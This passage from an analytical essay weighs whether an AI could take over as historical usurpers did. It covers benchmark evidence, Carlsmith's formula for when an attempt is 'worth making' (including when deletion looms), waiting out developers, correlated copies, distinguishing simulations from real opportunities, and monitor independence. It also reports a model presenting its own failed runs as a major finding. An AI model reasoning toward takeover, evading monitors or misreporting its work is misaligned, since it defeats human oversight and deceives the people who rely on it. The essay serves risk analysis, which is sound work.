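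However, the conversations in all three 2025 experiments were short, and participants risked little by changing their minds. A plotter has to persuade a colonel to risk execution. Singh's interviews with Ghanaian officers suggest that the colonel mostly wants to know who will win, so a good argument may matter less than the sight of tanks outside the radio station. An AI that talks to millions of people at once might create an impression of widespread support, but no experiment has tested anything like this. AI already seems to persuade better than most people in text, but nobody knows how much of this advantage would remain when the stakes are high.

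In forecasting, the best comparison is with "superforecasters", people who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the same questions about future events to people and AI models. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model then tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so they may well have caught up.

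Even if an AI matched the superforecasters, we would not know how much better a forecaster could get. If every event in a test had a 10% or 90% chance of happening, someone who knew those chances exactly would still score 0.09 on average. Scores near 0.08 could therefore be close to the limit, or far from it if the events were more predictable. Forecasting the next few months is also easier than forecasting the next several years. Philip Tetlock, who discovered the superforecasters, had earlier found that experts' political predictions were little better than chance about five years ahead. An AI could therefore be the best forecaster in the world and still be unable to predict political events that far ahead.

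### Games, bargains and business

Games test strategy more directly, though they leave out a lot. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and often betray each other. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. But Patel's objection to games applies here, because the players start with roughly equal forces. Skill therefore matters more than it would if one player began as a colonel and another as head of the army.

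General-purpose models have also been improving at games. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of their games at base difficulty in six months. The player builds a deck of cards and plans many moves ahead under uncertainty. But it is a single-player game, so there is nobody to persuade or deceive. It also has many harder settings, so the win rate at base difficulty doesn't show that the models are better than the best players.

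Bargaining is harder to judge. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reported on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another well over 100,000 times. Warm negotiators generally did better, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Because the AIs bargained with each other, the results don't show whether an AI would get a better deal than a skilled diplomat.

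Seizing power and keeping it takes years, so tests of long-term management may be the most relevant. In early 2025, Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, had models run a simulated vending machine. Each started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried, but in its worst run it finished with less than $500.

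Anthropic then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The shop lost money, although newer models ran it better later that year. Both trials used models well over a year older than Fable 5.2, so they are weak evidence about current ability. They do show that an AI can persuade people well in an experiment and still be easily persuaded itself.

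The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human evaluators judge whether the results are as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8. The rate is rising quickly, but clients would still have rejected most of Fable 5's work.

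*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that the group applies to its employees. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on open-ended ones that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a major finding about those models.

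*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the results were better in November, but that no model met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. Yet *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the group's index of benchmark results.

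Making a chart and leading an insurrection both require noticing when a plan has gone wrong, though they are otherwise very different tasks. Louis-Napoleon failed in Strasbourg because he misjudged how much support he had. A model that mistakes its own error for a discovery might make the same kind of misjudgment.

### Best performance and usual performance

Current models are also less reliable than their best results suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose questions that at least one leading model had sometimes got wrong, and arranged them in groups of four closely related versions.

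The five best models could do nearly all of the tasks, and their main weakness was inconsistency. They answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and for every group of questions they found a right answer at least once in several attempts. But the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the versions in a group. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

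A takeover plan would have many steps, so small failure rates could matter. If each of 50 steps has an independent 97% chance of success and a single failure ruins the plan, the plan works about 22% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it works about 95% of the time. Real plans can usually survive some mistakes, since an agent that notices a mistake can often repair it. Many of the errors in this test also involved pictures that a plotter might never need to look at. Still, an AI would need better than 97% reliability on any steps it couldn't repeat or repair.

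Human usurpers weren't reliable either. Napoleon gave a bad speech during his own coup, but he had an army outside, and its soldiers might forgive a bad speech more readily than the engineers watching an AI would forgive a suspicious command. How reliable an AI must be therefore depends on how closely people are watching it and how much they already trust it.

The same models can be extraordinarily good at harder problems. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Mathematics is the field that Grace's footnote describes, where an AI that beats the best individual has beaten everyone. A mathematician can also try a thousand approaches and publish only the one that works, so occasional brilliance is enough. Someone commanding a regiment can't discard mistakes this way, such as an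 order to attack the wrong building.

### Superhuman by definition

None of these shortcomings refutes premise 2, because its defenders stipulate an AI that is superhuman in the abilities that win power, and Fable 5.2 is not that AI. The stipulated AI wouldn't mistake its own errors for discoveries or sell metal cubes at a loss. If someone shows that a particular AI lacks one of the required abilities, defenders can say that it isn't yet the AI they mean. This makes premise 2 true by definition, so the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can build such a system.

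The way developers train AI gives some reason to doubt that it is superhuman at winning power. They can automatically check a proof or a program and reward the model for getting it right, millions of times over. Barak and Edelman note that training gets much harder when the reward comes only after a long series of actions. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a model gets through 100 actions only 0.6% of the time, so it seldom receives a useful signal. Researchers also can't replay an election to try a different move, as they can with a game of chess. Coup attempts are comparatively rare, and most left poor records of what the plotters were thinking.

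However, AI may acquire these abilities through training on other things. Nobody built Claude 3.5 Sonnet specially to win arguments or GPT-4.5 to forecast elections. Both learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Claude beat paid human persuaders while GPT-4.5 came fairly close to the best human forecasters. This suggests that some social abilities develop along with general ones. Models have also improved steeply between generations on paid work, so it is risky to assume that their remaining weaknesses will last. AI seems quite likely to eventually surpass the best humans at persuasion and at forecasts over months. It is much less clear whether AI could run a conspiracy for years without a serious mistake, since no existing test comes close to measuring that.

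Being superhuman in these abilities might not be enough to win power. An AI that persuades slightly better than the best politician might win over a few more people in every hundred, which could decide a close election but wouldn't disarm a hostile army. Its forecasts would help most against opponents who had no comparable ones. Grace thinks the total amount of mental work matters too. She writes that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could.

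Patel's example of automated firms suggests that an AI merely very good at engineering and running companies could also gain power. It could become indispensable, and people might give it authority because they profited from doing so. Skills such as coding would then win power without a usurper's talents, and the careers of Caesar and Lenin would be a poor guide to how that happened.

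## Whether an AI could choose its moment or try many times

Premise 4 of the upper-tail reply is that an AI's circumstances would be no worse than the usurpers' were. This looks doubtful for an AI that acts alone and immediately. But defenders of the reply can concede that the famous usurpers were lucky and still argue that an AI might not need luck.

An AI might avoid bad circumstances by waiting and overcome bad luck by trying many times. There might also be so many AI systems that none of them would need to be brilliant or lucky.

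### When an attempt is worth making

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks when trying to take over would be rational from an AI's own point of view. He assumes an AI that can make plans and carry them out, and that cares about results in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. Its choice then depends on five things:

- how much it values its best alternative to a takeover
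- how much it values having taken over
- how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes trying and failing

In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie, steal and then live abroad under a false name. If she likes her job, those odds may be far too low for her to try.

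We can turn the framework into a formula. Let W be the value of winning, minus whatever the AI dislikes about the path to it. Let F be the value of failing and A the value of the best alternative. An attempt with a chance p of success is worthwhile if pW + (1 − p)F is greater than A, which means that

p > (A − F) ÷ (W − F)

If winning is worth 100 to an AI, failing 0 and not trying 40, it should try only if its chance of winning is above 40%. If its developers are about to delete it, so that not trying is worth only 5, a 6% chance is enough.

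Like the plotters in Capozza's model of coups, an AI that reasons this way would pass up many attempts that a reckless usurper would make, so the attempts it did make would succeed more often. An AI takeover could still be unlikely, because the AI might never find an attempt worth making.

Carlsmith thinks the classic case for worrying about AI relies heavily on the assumption that a superintelligent AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI could ignore the consequences of failure, and it could probably find a way that didn't involve anything it objected to. If takeover is harder, it's much less clear that the AI would try. The usurpers' careers are evidence only about this harder kind of takeover.

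### Waiting for better circumstances

In the threshold model, waiting for good circumstances could greatly raise an actor's chance of success. An actor as skilled as the average winner had a 2.3% chance when skill and luck varied equally. Suppose that half the variance of luck comes from circumstances, which the actor can see in advance, and half from chance. If he waits for circumstances among the best 5%, his chance rises to about 24%, and if he waits for the best 1%, it rises to about 44%.

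But good circumstances may take a long time to arrive. If circumstances change once a year, the best 1% come along once a century on average. A human plotter would be dead by then, but an AI doesn't age, which seems at first to be a large advantage.

However, an AI model may be in use only briefly. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might change the AI's goals, and that its developers might abandon it because a better model had appeared or because the board had fired the chief executive. For the AI, a successor with different goals could be as bad as defeat. The post suggests that the AI would compare how fast its goals were decaying with how fast its chances were improving, and settle on a compromise.

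Suppose circumstances change every month, and each month there is a 5% chance that the developers replace the AI or discover its plan. If the AI waits for a month among the best 5% for a takeover, it has about an even chance of seeing one in time, and its overall chance of taking over is about 12%. Waiting for the best 1% lowers this to about 7%, because the developers usually replace the AI or discover its plan first. Patience still makes the AI about five times as likely to take over as it would be if it acted at once. If the monthly risk is 20%, waiting for the best 5% gives it only about a 5% chance of taking over.

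An AI could in effect wait much longer if its successors shared its goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers this possibility for "early schemers", AI systems that hide their true goals but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In the post's opening story, one such system never tries to take over because no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught. A more capable successor takes over instead.

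Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, doubts that early schemers could count on a successor to win power for them. An AI that wanted power for itself would gain nothing from a successor's victory. It could try to give the next system its own goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and its developers had already failed to give it the goals they intended while working openly. Redwood therefore proposes compensating such systems if they admit to being misaligned and help make later ones safe. In Carlsmith's terms, this would raise the value of the AI's best alternative to seeking power.

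Rivals can also force an actor to move early. Spain's power in the Americas was growing, so an expedition a few years later might have had better odds than Cortés's, but someone else might have led it. An AI that expected other AI systems to overtake it would have a similar reason to hurry. If its chance of success is 30% now and would be 80% in two years, but there is a 70% chance that a rival acts first, waiting lowers its chance to 24%. The first serious attempts might therefore come from systems that were not ready, which people would have a better chance of defeating.

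### Why good timing often fails

Human plotters choose their moment too, and about half of all coups fail. Some who failed knew the odds were poor but acted because they expected arrest or dismissal. Others, like Louis-Napoleon at Strasbourg, wrongly thought the moment was good. An AI might judge better, but it would have no earlier AI takeovers to learn from.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, points out that these odds would be hard to estimate because nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and such a conflict might be unlike any earlier war. Both sides would face this difficulty. An actor who waits for the moment that looks best will also tend to pick one he has overrated, because overrating a moment makes it look better.

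The AI's opponents can also choose their moment. Goldstein uses a standard model in which war destroys some of the resources the two sides are fighting over. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, fighting is worth 40% of the total to each. Any deal that gives both sides more than 40% is better for them than war. But if one side is growing stronger, it can't easily convince the other that it will keep the deal later. The declining side then has a reason to attack while it still can, and the rising side, expecting this, has a reason to attack first.

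An AI that waits for its chances to improve is a rising power in this sense. Waiting is safe for it only while people don't know its goals or don't believe it is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same dilemma and reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control.

The AI also might not calculate this carefully. In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait*, one reader expected that some of the least capable systems that could take over would act too early and others would wait too long. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of success would be fairly rational. A third doubted that takeover would be the obvious strategy, because an agent weaker than the rest of the world combined can usually pursue its goals in less dangerous ways. This seems right for most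 agents, but a small minority that disagreed would be enough to produce some attempts.

### Trying many times

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of n independent attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 30 independent attempts has a 2.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. A human usurper seldom gets 30 attempts, because failure usually means death or prison. But an AI might run as 30 copies, and developers might lose control of one copy while keeping control of the others.

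The result depends almost entirely on the attempts being independent. If every attempt would succeed or fail for the same reason, such as whether the army would obey a certain kind of order, then the thirtieth attempt fails if the first did, and the overall chance of success stays near 2.3%. In an intermediate case, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that society is vulnerable, and that each attempt has a 23% chance of success if it is and no chance otherwise. A single attempt still has a 2.3% chance overall.

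| Attempts | All independent | Possible only if society is vulnerable | All decided by the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% | 9% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 50% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 2.3% |

In the middle case, even a million attempts couldn't raise the chance of success above 10%. Repeated attempts can make up for bad luck, but not for bad circumstances, unless the attempts are far enough apart for the circumstances to change.

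Copies of one AI are likely to be less independent than different people are. If one copy has overlooked a weakness in its plan, the rest probably have too. Carlsmith notes that copies are also highly correlated in whether they are aligned with human wishes, and that some correlation probably extends to later models and to models that other companies have trained in similar ways. So if one copy wants to take over, many others may want to as well. This makes more attempts likely, but each additional attempt adds less to the overall chance of success because it may fail for the same reasons as the others.

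Early failures also put defenders on guard. If each failed attempt halves the next one's chance of success, the total chance never exceeds about 4.5%, however many attempts there are. If each failure lowers the next chance by only a twentieth, 30 attempts still give about 30%. The second assumption may be closer to the truth for small incidents that go unnoticed or are soon forgotten. A dramatic failure would presumably reduce later chances much more, and developers, unlike Roman emperors, could respond by withdrawing every copy of the offender on the same day. Attackers can also learn from failure, as Trotsky did from the failed 1905 revolution.

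### Whether anyone wins

If there are many attempts, what matters is whether any actor would win, rather than whether a particular one would. If people lost control of the future to the thirtieth AI, the failure of the first 29 would not make them any better off.

A list of winners is much better evidence when there can be many attempts. An Aztec who wanted to know whether the empire was in danger had little reason to care about any particular Spanish captain's chances. Cortés was the third captain to arrive from Cuba in three years, and if he had failed there would probably have been a fourth. Counting empires instead of expeditions, as Kokotajlo does, is the right way to estimate an empire's chances of survival, though it is a poor way to estimate a captain's chances of success.

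The choice of targets can still introduce survivorship bias, so we would need to count the states that survived repeated attempts as well as those that fell. As a rough example, plotters have carried out about 245 successful coups since 1950. If there were 150 independent countries in an average year, the rate was about 2% per country per year. At that rate, if every year were an independent trial, a country would have about a 64% chance of at least one successful coup in 50 years. But coups are concentrated in certain countries, and luck probably doesn't explain why many others have had none in 75 years.

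An AI takeover would target the whole world. Many people have wanted to rule it, and none has succeeded. This is some evidence that the world is harder to capture than a country. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because until recently no ruler could send an order around the world in less than several weeks.

### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on comparing an AI with gifted individuals. He assumed an AI that could do roughly what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer, and adapted figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the AI would take about 10^30 operations, and running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same amount of computing power to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run 300 million copies for a year. That many copies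 would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more copies.

Karnofsky thinks humanity would be in serious trouble if a population of that size worked together against it, even if no member was cleverer than an ordinary professional. Such a population would not need Caesar's talent or luck.

Karnofsky's number of copies no longer seems far-fetched. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. Those figures are for the world's chips, while Karnofsky's was for one developer. Estimates also vary widely with the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) put OpenAI's capacity at about 7 million workers, whereas dividing the company's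 computing power by a human brain's gave only around 100,000. It also warned that AI systems could not yet do every task people do, so these agents aren't equivalent to human workers.

It is harder to say what large numbers of copies can achieve. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling all the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, but doubling the inputs to research may not double progress, because two teams may make the same discovery. Trammell is writing about technology, but the point should also apply to strategy. A million copies of an AI that all have the same idea are not much better at planning than one, though they would be far better at carrying out a plan with a million separate jobs.

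Karnofsky compares his AI population to people before a revolution, who avoid doomed attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together. That changes the reference class from usurpers to revolts, which have a mixed record. In Jamaica in 1760, enslaved people outnumbered white colonists by roughly ten to one, but the colonists and their allies still crushed Tacky's Revolt. In Saint-Domingue, a revolt that began in 1791 led to Haiti's independence. Numbers evidently help, but weapons, outside support and the ability to act together also matter.

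AI copies might coordinate more easily than people do because they could be very similar. But Carlsmith points out that even identical copies might each want power for themselves, like clones of a selfish person, and that people could monitor their communications. Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. If each of 100 members had an independent 1% chance of revealing the plot, it would stay secret only 37% of the time. Copies' choices are unlikely to be independent, so they might nearly all keep the secret or nearly all be willing to reveal it.

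### An AI's position and a usurper's

Most successful usurpers began with some recognised position, and even Cortés had a commission, although he exceeded it. An AI has no authority of its own, so it is closer to the outsiders in the coup data.

Developers can test an AI in ways that no government could test a general. The Roman Senate could not run an experiment to find out whether Caesar would cross the Rubicon, but developers can give many copies of an AI a simulated chance to seize power and count how many take it. This can reveal a great deal about the AI's intentions unless it can tell the simulation from a real opportunity, which a capable AI might sometimes be able to do.

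Caesar needed years to build an army, but people may give an AI most of what it needs to seize power. Karnofsky expects companies to run huge numbers of AI systems and put them in charge of important work because this is profitable. The systems would then only have to behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grew. Carlsmith thinks we are probably heading for a "global vulnerability condition", in which people stay in control only because they have restricted what AI systems can do or because those systems choose not to seize power.

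Premise 4 therefore seems false for a closely watched AI with no responsibilities, but quite plausible for AI systems that already run much of the economy and the armed forces. Defenders of the argument can fairly assume the latter, but the AI's skill then matters less, as it does in coups by insiders.

People defending human control would also have AI, unlike the victims of Caesar or Pizarro. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligent AI to appear in a world already full of slightly weaker systems, some of which would be guarding it. Other companies' systems would also be nearly as capable. He worries that the guards might cooperate with the AI they were guarding, or stop obeying people for reasons of their own. Karnofsky likewise thinks a balance of power among AI systems is not very reassuring if they share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to work together.

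The protection these guards give depends on how independent they are, just as the value of repeated attempts does. If three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same action only once in a thousand times. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three miss the same 10%. Companies that train their monitors differently from the AI being monitored should therefore be safer, though it's uncertain how different today's training methods make the monitors.
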